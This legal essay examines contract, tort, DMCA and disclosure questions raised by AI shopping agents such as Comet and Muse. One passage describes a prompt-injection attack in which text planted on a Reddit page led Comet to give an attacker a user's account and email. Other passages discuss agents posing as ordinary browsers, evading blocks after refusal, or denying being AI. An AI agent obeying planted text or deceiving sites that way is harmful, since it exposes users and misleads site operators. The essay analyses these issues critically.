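An agent may also press "I agree" itself. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that every US state except New York has adopted, covers contracts made by "electronic agents". These are programs that a person uses to start an action, or respond to electronic records, without human review. Under the Massachusetts version, the General Court's *Section 14*, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with an individual.

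The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 prevents a court from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, but only if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

Both statutes cover today's agents. An agent that depends on its user's request still falls within UETA, since UETA's definition allows the user to set a task and then leave the software to act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* also treats UETA as covering agents that buy for users, including when they make mistakes.

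The statutes mostly just stop a user from arguing that a click doesn't count because a machine made it. Ordinary contract law still decides which terms became part of the deal. A click on "I agree" can serve as an electronic signature if the usual requirements of notice and assent are met, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. UETA also applies only between parties that have agreed to deal electronically. A shop that bans agents might argue that it never agreed to deal with one, but it would gain little, because its contract claim depends on the agent's click being valid.

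No published American ruling appears to decide whether a language model's click on "I agree" binds its user. In *Contracting by Agent*, the law firm FBT Gibbons expects courts to use familiar doctrine but to have trouble identifying the moment of assent. That moment could be the user's original instruction, an approval in the chat or the agent's click on the shop's website, perhaps weeks later. A user's approval in the chat may cover only the price, not the website's terms.

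The best argument for binding the user is that accepting the terms was part of the task. Someone who asks an agent to buy a filter wants it to do whatever a buyer normally has to do, and most checkouts require buyers to accept some terms. The shop also cannot see the user's instructions. If the agent should have asked the user first and didn't, it seems fairer for the user or the developer to bear the consequences than for the shop, which received a valid sign-in and a click.

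The argument that users are bound by terms their agents accept weakens as the terms become more surprising. FBT Gibbons gives the example of a household agent that buys a replacement product under terms that turn the purchase into a subscription. A user who asks for one filter has hardly authorized monthly deliveries. The firm also thinks users may have more success arguing that terms are unconscionable, meaning too unfair to enforce. Courts often reject that argument because the customer had a chance to read the terms, but a user whose agent handled the checkout had no such chance. A shop could reply that the user gave up that chance by using an agent, which is reasonable for ordinary terms but weak for a hidden subscription.

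European lawyers reach a similar position through different reasoning. Tech Policy Press' *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting* describes the agent as a technical means of expressing the user's will. The agent's click binds the user only if the agent had authority that the user can be held to and the shop followed the rules for online contracts, such as letting the buyer review and correct the order.

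### What the agent saw

Suppose instead that the agent clicks nothing but reads a line saying that the shop forbids AI agents. If the user is treated as knowing what the agent read, browsewrap becomes much more powerful, because people would be bound by terms they never saw but their software did read.

Agency law, which governs people who act for others, has a rule that could produce this result. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law from 2006, a principal has notice of a fact that an agent knows or has reason to know, if the fact is material to the agent's duties. Suppose a company sends an employee to buy supplies, and the employee reads a sign saying that all sales are final. Even if the employee never mentions the sign, the company cannot later claim ignorance of it. The main exception is for an agent who acts against the principal's interests.

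But the rule covers only agents who are persons. The *Restatement* states that a computer program cannot be an agent in this sense, and the Ninth Circuit took the same view when it called the Assistant a tool. The official commentary to UETA also treats an electronic agent as a tool and makes the person who uses it responsible for the results. That works well for a click, which is an act, but it does not follow that a tool's owner knows everything that passes through it. A laptop can download a 30-page contract and process every word without its owner knowing what is on page 19.

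A browsing agent is more like the employee than the laptop is, because it can interpret a notice and change what it does. The policy behind the agency rule also seems to apply. Courts impute knowledge partly to stop people from avoiding inconvenient facts by sending someone else, and a user who sends software can avoid them in the same way. A court that agreed might create an equivalent rule for software, but it would be making new law.

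Singapore's highest court faced a related problem in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), where trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate. To decide whether one side had known of the other's mistake, the majority looked at what the programmer knew when writing the software. That made sense for a program that always responds to the same input in the same way. The developer of a browsing agent doesn't know which shops it will visit or what notices they will post, so a court taking the same approach would rarely find that the developer knew a particular shop's terms.

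Even if a court imputed to the user what the agent read, it would need to adjust the test for conspicuous notice. The test in *Berman* and *Chabolla* depends on how a reasonable person would see the size, color and position of the type. An agent that works from the text of a page may receive a faint gray line in the same form as the headline. But a footer link labeled "Terms of Use" gives the agent no more information than it gave Nguyen, unless the agent opens it.

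The legal position changes if the agent reports what it found. A user who reads in the chat that a shop forbids AI agents, and tells the agent to go ahead, has actual knowledge, like the customer at the apple stand. The pop-up that Amazon showed Muse users had much the same effect. This gives developers an awkward incentive to build agents that never open the terms, because a user who doesn't know the terms is probably bound by fewer contracts. A careful agent that reports them creates a written record that the user knew.

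### Terms for visitors who are logged out

Knowledge of the terms matters only if they cover the visit. In the Northern District of California's *Meta Platforms, Inc. v. Bright Data Ltd* (2024), Meta lost because its terms did not cover the scraping at issue. Bright Data, an Israeli company, scraped public pages on Facebook and Instagram and sold the results, including a set of 615 million Instagram records for $860,000. It used accounts on both services for advertising and admitted that it had accepted their terms when it held those accounts. Meta sued it for breaching the terms' ban on automated collection.

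Judge Edward Chen, who had also decided *hiQ*, found no evidence that Bright Data had scraped while logged in. Its tools could get past CAPTCHAs, but this does not show that it entered a password-protected area. The contract claim therefore depended on whether the terms covered logged-out scraping.

The terms governed "your use" of Facebook and Instagram. Meta argued that anyone who visits Facebook uses it, because the visit sends a request to Meta's servers. Chen disagreed, because the terms described personalized feeds, advertisements and account rules, all of which implied a logged-in member. Facebook's 2009 terms had expressly covered people who visited without registering, but Meta had since removed that clause. Chen resolved any remaining doubt against Meta because it had written the terms. On this reading, Bright Data was in the same position as a visitor with no account when it scraped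 without logging in.

Bright Data had closed its accounts in December 2022 but kept scraping. Meta cited a clause that keeps some promises in force after an account closes. Chen thought it absurd that someone who opened an account for a few minutes could permanently lose a freedom everyone else still had.

Meta has since rewritten its terms. A copy published by ConductAtlas bans automated collection "regardless of whether" it happens while the visitor is logged in to a Facebook account. The ban now covers account holders even when they are logged out, so a company in Bright Data's position could now breach the terms if it kept an account for its advertising. The change has less effect on people without accounts. Chen noted that they could not see the terms until they began to sign up, and wrote that such terms cannot apply to them "as a matter of basic contract law".

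That remark is hard to reconcile with *Register.com* when a stranger has received the terms in a letter and so knows them, as Verio did. The two cases are consistent if Meta's old terms were never an offer to logged-out visitors. If a site operator now addresses its terms to everyone and sends a copy to a developer, it can make the apple-stand argument again, and courts in California and New York might answer it differently.

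### Has the user accepted?

When nobody has clicked or opened anything, as in Case 1, the user has almost certainly not accepted the shop's terms. The agent compared prices on public pages, and under *Nguyen* a footer link creates no contract with a visitor who doesn't know about the terms it leads to. Amazon's statement that anyone who uses its services agrees to its conditions does not change this for a visitor who has never seen it. The developer is more likely to be bound, because it may know the terms from a letter or have accepted them for some other purpose.

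If an agent clicks "I agree" and no human sees the terms, the user has probably still accepted them, because the electronic-agent statutes allow acceptance this way and the click was an ordinary part of the task. The website's operator must still provide a clear notice and a button whose meaning is plain, and will probably have trouble enforcing a term that the user could not have anticipated. A ban on agents is an ordinary kind of promise even when an agent accepts it, and the user breaks it by letting the agent continue.

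A user who clicked through a site's terms years ago without reading them has still accepted them, and most purchases in Cases 2 to 4 fit this description. The dispute will usually be about which version applies. In *Jackson v. Amazon* (2023), the Ninth Circuit refused to hold a delivery driver to new terms because Amazon had not shown that its email gave him adequate notice of them. Amazon's August 2026 revision also came by email, so a customer who never received it could raise the same objection. But the customer may have accepted the revision if the agent has since pressed an order button beside a clear notice of the current terms.

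A teenager who shops through a parent's account has the strongest argument that they never agreed to the terms. Only the parent clicked to accept them, and a clause written to bind the whole household does not show that the teenager had notice of it.

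## What a site can claim when its terms are broken

On Sunday, September 20, 2026, Amazon began blocking Meta's agent, Muse, and the next day it filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. Seven weeks earlier, the Ninth Circuit had ruled that users of Perplexity's browser, Comet, were probably the ones accessing Amazon's store, not Perplexity. Amazon's original complaint had relied only on the CFAA and its California counterpart, as The Fashion Law notes in *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* (2026). In the pop-up shown to Muse users, Amazon relied instead on the Conditions of Use that customers had agreed to.

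Amazon argues that an agent should behave like a food delivery app, which leaves out restaurants that don't want to take part. According to Constantin, Amazon also complained that Meta had never said Muse would visit the store, that Muse does not identify itself while browsing, and that it appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta refused to remove Amazon from Muse and did not answer reporters' questions about the block. When it launched Muse, Meta said the agent cannot see passwords or payment methods. That answers only part of the complaint, since Meta could still store a login that the agent cannot see. Amazon's comparison is also imperfect, because a delivery app brings a restaurant orders from new customers, while Muse signs in as an existing Amazon customer.

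In its amended complaint, Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that its own servers contradicted. The accusation probably concerns Perplexity's argument, summarized by Wilson Sonsini, that no Perplexity computer ever accessed Amazon's servers. If Amazon proves that one did, the Ninth Circuit's ruling loses its main factual support and the hacking claims become much stronger. No court appears to have ruled on the accusation yet.

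Amazon has a contract claim against Perplexity only if Perplexity accepted Amazon's terms. It may have accepted them when it opened the accounts it used for Buy with Pro, its earlier shopping feature, much as hiQ accepted LinkedIn's agreement by buying advertising. If it did not, the only relevant contracts are between Amazon and its customers, and Amazon must either sue those customers or find a tort that makes Perplexity liable for what they did.

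### Suing the customer

In California, a company suing for breach of contract has to show that a contract existed, that it kept its side of the contract, that the other party broke theirs, and that damage resulted (Alsup, 2024, in the scraping case *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd*). In Case 2, the user accepted terms that ban agents, then had an agent buy a coffee filter through their account. If the shop can show that an agent made the purchase, it then only has to prove damage, which is difficult.

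X Corp., which owns the social network X, had the same trouble. It sued Bright Data, the scraping company that Meta also sued, for evading its technical limits and selling the data it collected. Judge William Alsup dismissed the whole complaint in May 2024. X's claims about access to its systems failed mainly because it had not adequately alleged damage, according to JD Supra. X then submitted detailed figures about its servers, and in November Alsup let most of the access claims proceed. A shop can expect more difficulty on this point against a customer who bought one filter than X had against a scraping company.

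A court normally awards enough money to put the injured company where it would have been if the other side had kept the promise. If the user had kept this promise by shopping by hand, the shop would have made the same sale and perhaps earned something from advertisements. The user could also have kept the promise by buying the filter elsewhere, which would have left the shop worse off than the breach did.

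Judges in California differ on whether a company must have suffered a real loss to sue for breach of its terms. In *BrandTotal*, the trial court was willing to award a token sum, whereas Judge Alsup required X to allege damage. A shop that sued a customer for a token sum, such as one dollar, would still spend thousands of dollars on lawyers.

### Fixed sums and closed accounts

A company can try to avoid having to prove its losses by stating in its terms how much a breach will cost, a sum known as liquidated damages. Since November 2024, X's terms have set a charge of $15,000 per million posts, or 1.5 cents a post, for anyone who views or collects more than a million in 24 hours. An agent doing an ordinary task would view far fewer than that.

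A shop could write a much harsher clause, such as a charge of $100 for every purchase by an agent, but California law makes such clauses hard to enforce against consumers. A fixed sum is void unless the actual loss would be impracticable or extremely difficult to calculate and the company made a reasonable attempt to estimate it. The shop could plausibly argue that nobody knows which advertisements a customer would have clicked, but it would have more trouble justifying $100 as a reasonable estimate of its loss.

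A site can close a customer's account without going to court or proving a loss. Under its conditions, Amazon may terminate accounts and cancel orders at its sole discretion, and it briefly closed some customers' accounts during the Perplexity dispute. This can be much worse for the customer than a claim for damages, since a person who loses an Amazon account may lose access to years of e-books and stored photographs over a $28 filter. Amazon also loses a customer, so it has reason to block the agent and leave the account open, as it did with Muse.

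### Inducing the customer's breach

The developer is a more attractive defendant, since one lawsuit can cover the conduct of all its users. Even a developer that has accepted no terms may be liable for inducing its users to break theirs. To win such a claim, the site operator must show that it had a valid contract with a user, that the developer knew about it, and that the developer intentionally induced a breach or disruption that caused damage. Alsup took this test from *Pacific Gas & Electric v. Bear Stearns*, a 1990 case in which a utility accused an investment bank of encouraging one of its power suppliers to look for a way out of a long contract.

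Amazon can easily show that Perplexity knew about the Conditions of Use. In his October 2025 letter, Kaba cited them and their rules on agents, and demanded that Perplexity stop "using, enabling, or deploying" Comet's agents to enter the store covertly.

Inducement is more open to argument. X alleged that Bright Data sold tools for collecting X's data in forbidden ways, so that Bright Data's customers broke X's terms as well, and Alsup thought this enough for the claim to proceed. Perplexity also supplies a tool that users can use to break a contract. But Bright Data's product was a way around websites' limits, allegedly advertised with a "99.99% success rate", while Comet is a general browser that works just as well in shops that welcome agents. Perplexity can say that its users choose to send the agent to Amazon, and that foreseeing a breach is different from persuading someone to commit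 one. Amazon's best reply is that Perplexity released the August 2025 update to Comet to get past the block, if Amazon can show this.

Damage is again the main weakness of the claim. X alleged that scrapers had impaired its servers, and it also claimed the fees that Bright Data's customers would otherwise have paid for automated access through X's official data interface. A shop could make a similar claim for lost fees if it charged approved agents for access, but not if it barred all agents, because it would have no such fees to lose.

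The claim also fails if the user has no contract with the shop. In Case 1, where the agent compares prices on public pages, the user has not accepted any terms, so the developer has not induced a breach.

### Trespass to a server

Trespass to chattels is the old tort of interfering with someone's movable property. Because a company's servers are its property, it can bring this claim against a visitor who never agreed to the site's terms.

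eBay did so in 2000 against Bidder's Edge, a website that let people search many auction sites at once. Bidder's Edge had a robot that sent eBay about 100,000 requests a day, roughly 1.5 percent of the requests eBay received. Although the load was small, a federal judge in California granted a preliminary injunction. He reasoned that if he allowed this robot, other companies would send their own, and together they might overwhelm eBay's system.

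Three years later, the California Supreme Court made the tort harder to use in *Intel v. Hamidi*. Ken Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, had sent six emails criticizing the company to as many as 35,000 of its employees over nearly two years. Intel told him to stop, and its staff spent time trying to block him. The court ruled for Hamidi by four votes to three because his messages had neither damaged Intel's computers nor slowed them down. Under the ruling, an owner must show that the interference impaired the property or took away its use for a substantial time. The cost of keeping an intruder out does not meet that test, though it can count as a loss under the CFAA.

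X's second complaint against Bright Data illustrates the kind of harm that can satisfy a judge after *Hamidi*. X alleged that each scraper burdened its servers at least a million times as much as an ordinary user did. Scrapers made up only three to five percent of its total traffic, but they concentrated on certain parts of the site, where they sometimes accounted for 99 percent of requests. They also requested rarely viewed material, which X had to fetch from more expensive storage. X said it therefore bought 10 to 20 percent more server capacity than it otherwise needed, at a cost of over $100 million a year, and still suffered intermittent failures. Alsup accepted the extra capacity as a measure of how far scrapers had impaired the original servers, though X still had to prove these allegations.

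A browsing agent on an errand puts far less load than this on a shop. It opens perhaps a few dozen pages, some of which its user would have opened by hand. The argument from *Bidder's Edge* about what would happen if everyone did the same is also weaker for errands, because the number of people who want a coffee filter limits the number of visits. Standing instructions could produce much more traffic. An agent that checked one price every minute for a month would make 43,200 requests, and a few thousand users doing the same could be a real burden on a small shop.

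### Getting past a technical block

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 federal statute, forbids people to circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work, or to supply tools for doing so. The section appeals to site operators because a court can award $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention without proof of loss. A developer liable for a thousand acts could owe at least $200,000.

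A written request to stay away is not a technological measure. robots.txt is a file in which a website's owner lists the pages that robots should leave alone. In *Ziff Davis v. OpenAI* (December 2025), Judge Sidney Stein held that ignoring this file is not circumvention (Sookman 2025, *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling*). By the same reasoning, an agent does not violate section 1201 merely by breaking a ban in the terms of service.

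Judges disagree about how to treat technical barriers. According to Internet Cases, Google protects its search results with SearchGuard, which uses CAPTCHAs and other tests to tell people from automated visitors. SerpApi, which sells data from Google's results, allegedly bypassed it, and Google and Reddit both sued.

On July 20, 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed Google's DMCA claims, as PPC Land reports in *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy*. The dismissal was permanent for results that contain no copyrighted material. Google could amend its claims for results that include some, such as a licensed photograph, if it alleged that the copyright owners had authorized SearchGuard to protect their works. Google amended its complaint, but SerpApi (2026) argued in a motion filed on August 24 that Google had still not plausibly alleged any such authorization.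 The court scheduled a hearing for September 29.

Reddit did better in New York, where it sued SerpApi, Perplexity and others in October 2025 over Reddit posts they had allegedly taken from Google's search results. According to Reddit's *Complaint* (2025), Perplexity's citations to Reddit rose forty-fold after Reddit told it to stop. Judge Paul Engelmayer found in late July 2026 that SearchGuard does control access to online works, according to MLex's *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs. Perplexity AI, SerpAPI* (2026). Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) reports that he let most of the DMCA claims and a civil conspiracy claim proceed, but dismissed a claim about supplying technology that enables copying.

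The difference between the rulings is odd because Reddit's position looks weaker than Google's in one respect. Google built SearchGuard, while Reddit is suing over another company's barrier. Reddit's users also generally keep the copyright in their posts, as Search Engine World points out in *Reddit’s DMCA Case Against Scrapers Survives, Despite Google’s Earlier Loss*. Both judges decided only whether the complaints stated a valid claim, so neither ruling establishes what the defendants did.

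A shop might bring the same claim in Case 4, where the agent gets past a block. Photographs and product descriptions are often copyrighted, but the copyright may belong to the filter's manufacturer. Under Gonzalez Rogers' approach, the shop would then need the manufacturer's authorization. The shop also lets the account holder view all of these photographs, though it could argue that this permission covers people and not agents. It is uncertain whether a court would accept that distinction under a copyright statute.

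### When copyright law overrides a site's terms

Contract, trespass and inducing breach are state-law claims, so federal law can displace, or "preempt," them. The Copyright Act expressly bars state-law claims that amount to copyright claims under another name. Courts usually ask whether the state-law claim has an extra element, such as a broken promise, that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim. A judge can also find a claim preempted if it would obstruct the federal statute's purposes.

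Alsup used this broader approach in May 2024 to dismiss X's claims over the scraping and sale of posts. X's users own the copyright in what they write, and X has only a non-exclusive license. Yet X was using its terms to stop others from copying the posts, as if it owned them. Alsup thought this interfered with the users' right to decide who copies their work, and with the public's right to make fair use of posts and to copy facts that nobody owns, such as lists of followers.

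When X tried to revive these claims in November, Alsup compared it to a historian who fills a manuscript with other people's quotations and raw facts. If a second historian copies only those, the first may feel cheated but has no claim over the copying, though he might have one over how the second historian got the manuscript. Alsup therefore let X's claims about access to its servers proceed.

The method comes from Judge Pierre Leval, who also wrote the opinion in *Register.com*. According to *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For*, on Eric Goldman's blog, Leval asked in a case before *Bright Data* how far the state law's aims overlap with copyright's and how seriously the claim would conflict with the federal system. The law firm Skadden, in *District Court Adopts Broad View* (2024), called the *Bright Data* ruling arguably a significant departure from many years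 of rulings based on the extra-element test.

A judge in the same court used the older test in *Reddit v. Anthropic*. Reddit sued Anthropic in a San Francisco state court in June 2025, alleging that it had scraped Reddit posts to train its AI model Claude. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that Reddit's claims were really about copyright. Judge Trina Thompson sent the case back to state court on March 30, 2026. She found an extra element in each claim, including those for breach of contract, trespass to chattels and inducing breach, according to Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted* (2026). The extra element was the user agreement's limit on commercial scraping in the contract claim, and Reddit's privacy promises to its users in the claim for inducing breach.

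Thompson's ruling decided which court would hear the case, and Anthropic raised preemption again in state court. On August 12, Judge Harold Kahn heard nearly two hours of argument on it, according to Daily Journal's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing* (2026). *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit* (Miller, 2026) reports that Kahn seemed receptive to Reddit's privacy argument but did not indicate how he would rule. Alsup had rejected a similar privacy argument from X because X was willing to let others copy its users' posts for a fee. Reddit also sells AI companies access to its users' posts, so Anthropic can make the same point.

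Claims for unjust enrichment, which seek the profit a defendant unfairly made, are especially vulnerable to preemption. Judges Stein and Engelmayer held them preempted, but Judge Thompson did not.

Preemption will probably not help a user whose agent enters an account against the site's rules. A ban on agents in accounts governs who may enter and how, so it resembles the claims that Alsup allowed. A ban on collecting prices is more likely to be preempted, because prices are facts. A judge who agreed with Alsup might therefore refuse to enforce the part of Amazon's license that excludes collecting product listings and prices, even against a customer who had accepted it.

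### Ryanair and the Dutch fare comparison site

The Court of Justice of the European Union reached nearly the opposite result in *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015). PR Aviation, a Dutch company, ran a website where people could compare low-cost airlines' fares and book a flight for a commission. It collected Ryanair's fares automatically from the airline's website. Visitors had to tick a box to reach those fares, accepting terms that banned automated extraction for commercial purposes.

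A 1996 European directive protects databases by copyright if their selection or arrangement is original, and by a separate right if the maker invested substantially in assembling them. It also guarantees lawful users of a protected database some freedoms, such as extracting insubstantial parts if the maker has opened it to the public, and voids any contract term that removes those freedoms. PR Aviation claimed these freedoms. The court held that if neither form of protection covered Ryanair's data, the directive's guarantees did not apply, and Ryanair could restrict visitors by contract as far as national law allowed.

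A European company can therefore sometimes impose stricter terms on data that the directive does not protect than on data that it does. Alsup treated the lack of copyright in a list of followers as a reason to let anyone copy it, whereas the European court left the use of unprotected data to contract. A browsing agent that compares fares could put its user or developer in breach in the Netherlands under a term that Alsup would not enforce in California, if either had accepted it.

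### One filter and a million

The suits by X, Reddit and Google concern companies that collect pages in bulk, to sell them or to supply an AI product. An agent on a shopping errand opens relatively few pages and usually places an order. If the agent in Case 2 opens 30 pages to buy a $28 filter, and each page costs the shop a tenth of a cent to serve, the visit costs the shop three cents in serving costs.

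Lost advertising is harder to estimate. Amazon earned about $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*. If we assume, for illustration, that it took ten billion orders that year, it earned $6.86 from advertising per order. Suppose the shop in Case 2 earns the same amount per order and loses all of it when an agent does the shopping.

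| Loss to the shop | One purchase | A million purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Serving 30 pages | $0.03 | $30,000 |
| Lost advertising | $6.86 | $6,860,000 |
| Total | $6.89 | $6,890,000 |

This is a high estimate. Amazon also sells advertisements outside its store, such as on Prime Video, and a customer shopping by hand would have opened pages too. The estimate also assumes that the user would otherwise have bought the filter from the same shop. If the user would have gone elsewhere and the shop makes $4 on the sale, the shop gained $3.97 from the breach. If this were true of half of a million users, the total loss would fall from $6.89 million to $1.46 million.

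No shop would sue over a single purchase, because filing even the smallest claim in a California court costs $30, more than four times the loss. A million purchases would be worth suing over, but the shop would not file a separate case for each one, so inducing breach is the claim that matters most at that scale. If the terms charged $100 per purchase, the shop would bill $100 million for a loss of less than $7 million. That is the kind of gap that leads a court to call a fixed sum a penalty.

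A trespass claim looks weak even if an agent makes a million purchases. Spread over a year, the 30 million pages it would request come to about 82,000 a day, fewer than Bidder's Edge requested from the much smaller eBay of 1999. The shop also bears the cost of detecting agents, whether an agent makes a thousand purchases or a million, but under *Hamidi* that cost would not help a trespass claim.

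Amazon may want a court order keeping Perplexity out more than it wants money. Losing a few dollars of advertising per purchase would not support a preliminary injunction, because Amazon can calculate that loss and money can easily make up for it. The Ninth Circuit has already found Amazon's other evidence of harm thin. *Who's Really at the Keyboard?* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) advises retailers to start recording security harms, disruption to their business and attempts to get around their blocks.

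## Whether an agent must say that it is an agent

Amazon accuses both Comet and Muse of failing to identify themselves. A customer who accepted Amazon's Conditions of Use has arguably promised that any agent will identify itself, but many users haven't promised this to the shops their agents visit. Even without a contract, a developer could still wrong a shop by deceiving it.

To deceive someone is to intentionally lead them to believe something false. An agent's visit to a shop's website can deceive the shop's staff, because they rely on what the server records, even though the server itself has no beliefs. The agent's developer is usually responsible, because it decides how the agent presents itself and the user rarely knows.

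### Silence, borrowed names, lies and return visits

Silence is the easiest conduct to defend. An agent that browses and buys without identifying itself deceives the shop only if the shop has good reason to expect disclosure. Nobody would call it deceit if a customer in a hardware store didn't tell the clerk that a filter was for a neighbor. If no term requires disclosure and nobody has asked, an agent's silence probably wrongs no one. The case is less clear when the developer knows that a shop asks all agents to identify themselves, because the developer then knows the shop will take an unidentified visitor for a person.

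An agent that identifies itself as an ordinary browser is harder to judge. Comet did this by sending Google Chrome's user-agent string. Educated Guesswork points out that such strings have never been very accurate. Chrome's string also names Mozilla and Safari, because many sites withhold features from browsers they don't recognize. Vivaldi and Brave, which are built on the same code as Chrome, often send Chrome's string for the same reason.

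Compatibility is a fair reason for a new browser to use a familiar user-agent string, since its developer may only want pages to display properly. This defense is weaker after a shop has asked the developer for some distinguishing mark, as Amazon asked Perplexity. An agent can keep the familiar string and add a separate label, so compatibility doesn't explain a refusal. Even if the string had read "Comet", Amazon could not have told from it whether an agent or a person was shopping, because people also shop by hand in Comet.

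It is more clearly wrong for an agent to deny being an agent than to leave it unsaid. Suppose a shop's employee asks in a support chat whether the customer is a computer, and the agent answers no. The agent has misled the employee with a direct statement, which is wrong whether or not the user has accepted any terms. Ticking a box labeled "I am not a robot" is nearly the same, because the shop's staff put the question there and rely on the answers.

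Researchers and journalists sometimes have a good excuse for this kind of deception that an agent buying a coffee filter lacks. EFF cites a study in which researchers used browser automation to send Airbnb hosts inquiries from invented guests. Hosts were 16 percent less likely to accept guests with distinctively African American names than otherwise identical guests with distinctively white names. The researchers had reason to invent the guests because hosts who discriminate would probably not have admitted it to them. ProPublica's journalists similarly wrote a program that posed as an Amazon shopper without a Prime membership, and found that Amazon's ranking hid the best deals from many customers.

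An agent can also return to a shop that has recognized and refused it. If it comes back under the same name, it defies the refusal without deceiving anyone, and whether that is wrong depends on how much respect the refusal deserves. If the developer has changed the agent so that the shop no longer recognizes it, the staff will believe that the visitor they turned away has gone. This is deception even if the agent makes no false statement.

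### How many agents identify themselves

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 prominent agents: 12 chat assistants with tools, five browser agents and 13 platforms for automating business tasks. For 21 of the 30, they found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that the agent is an AI.

Seven of the 30 agents studied publish stable user-agent strings and network addresses that a website can check. Six use strings like Chrome's and connect from home or local addresses, so their visits resemble a person's. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent adds a digital signature to each request, which a site can check against a key OpenAI has published. A signature is much better evidence of identity than a user-agent string, which anyone can copy.

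These numbers describe what companies document, which may differ from what their agents do. Staufer and colleagues used public material and correspondence with developers, and did not test the agents' behavior. They stopped collecting at the end of 2025, before Muse and Dots existed. An agent with no documented practice may still identify itself. Many of the business platforms also leave disclosure to the companies that deploy them, and these platforms may seldom visit a shop. Even so, the index gives a site operator little reason to assume an agent will announce itself. For 16 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no clear statement on how the agent treats robots.txt or CAPTCHAs, or how it gets access to websites. Browser Use, one of the five browser agents, is marketed as browsing "like a human".

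### Why shops want to know

Kaba, Amazon's lawyer, argued that identification lets a shop monitor agents and restrict those that endanger customers' data or make shopping worse. Educated Guesswork describes a real example of the danger to data, an attack that the browser company Brave demonstrated on Comet. When the user asked for a summary of a Reddit page, text planted on that page led the agent to give an attacker the user's Perplexity account and email from their Gmail. A shop that knew which orders came through an agent with such a flaw could hold them until the customer confirmed them.

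Identification could also help a shop detect fraud. A thief with a stolen password and a customer's new agent may both use an account in ways the customer never has, and the shop has to tell them apart. Thieves will not identify themselves, but if legitimate agents carried a signature that was hard to forge, the shop could be more suspicious of automated visits that lacked one.

Educated Guesswork doubts that Amazon sued for security reasons alone, since every browser has flaws and criminals have easier methods, such as ordinary credit card fraud. That may be right about Amazon's motives, but a shop can have both commercial and good security reasons for wanting to know whether a visitor is an agent.

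Amazon extends its comparison with food delivery apps to services that shop in stores for their customers and to online travel agencies. It says they all operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part. The comparison works well for Buy with Pro, which ordered through Perplexity's own accounts, much as a delivery company lists the restaurant in its own app, takes the order and sends a courier. With Comet, the customer has the Amazon account, pays Amazon and receives Amazon's parcel, so the agent is more like a friend who phones in an order.

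The example of travel agencies is weaker, because travel sites have evidently not always waited for an airline's consent. Ryanair spent years in court objecting to Booking.com's sale of its tickets. Amazon's rule that an app must respect each seller's decision would also let other brands refuse Amazon. According to Insurance Journal, Amazon is developing a tool called Buy For Me, which lets customers shop from other brands inside Amazon's app.

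### Why developers keep quiet

In a blog post quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Amazon Threatens Perplexity to Back Off from Its Shopping Site*, Perplexity argued that a user's AI assistant has "exactly the same permissions you have". The company accused Amazon of denying people the right to hire labor or have someone act for them. This argument, if correct, would let the agent use the site but would not entitle it to hide what it is, because a human assistant with all her employer's permissions still shouldn't lie about who she is.

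A better defense of agents that hide what they are is that shops will use disclosure to shut out rivals. Ropes & Gray notes that the string Perplexity declined to use would have let Amazon block the Assistant as well as identify it. EFF observes that Amazon's own shopping assistant, Rufus, covers only products sold on Amazon, while Comet can compare several shops. Comet becomes much less useful if it cannot include the world's largest seller.

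EFF's brief also cites an estimate that undermining airfare comparison services cost travelers $7.3 billion a year. That figure concerns airlines and comes from an article on competition law, so it can't be applied to goods such as coffee filters. But shops can undermine price comparison in the same way, because a shop that can recognize an agent comparing prices can refuse it for that reason.

The risk that a site will exclude agents is a better reason for an agent to keep quiet about what it is than to lie about it. A car buyer may keep quiet about how much she can afford, because the dealer would use the answer against her, but she may not forge a rival dealer's offer. An agent that identifies itself as Chrome falls somewhere between the two, closer to silence if it does so to make pages display properly and closer to forgery if it does so to get past a site that has refused it.

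Amazon's security argument supports letting the shop know that an agent is present, and perhaps excluding an unsafe agent, but it doesn't justify excluding a safe one just because it ignores advertisements.

### A screen reader, a password manager and a personal shopper

Both arguments look different when applied to tools people already use, such as screen readers, which read web pages aloud for blind people. A screen reader does not normally identify itself to a site, and requiring it to would reveal the user's disability to every shop they visited. The shop's reasons for wanting to know are weak, because the user still makes every choice. EFF warns that websites could forbid screen readers altogether if they could control which tools their visitors use.

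The example also applies directly to agents, since some blind people may find it easier to tell an agent what to buy than to listen to a crowded page read aloud. Labeling the visitor only as an "AI agent" would not reveal their disability, but a shop that blocked every visitor with that label would shut them out.

A password manager stores a person's logins and fills them in. A flaw in one could expose many of a shop's customers, yet shops don't generally expect password managers to identify themselves. If risk to customers' data were enough to require disclosure, password managers would have to identify themselves too. Amazon can reply that a password manager does one predictable thing, whereas text in a product listing might cause an agent to buy something its user never wanted.

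The closest human match to an AI agent is a personal shopper. Suppose the user hires one, gives her the password to a shopping account and asks her to choose a filter. Like an agent, she makes decisions and can be tricked. Few people would think she must announce herself before looking at filters, but most would call it a lie if she phoned customer service and claimed to be the account holder.

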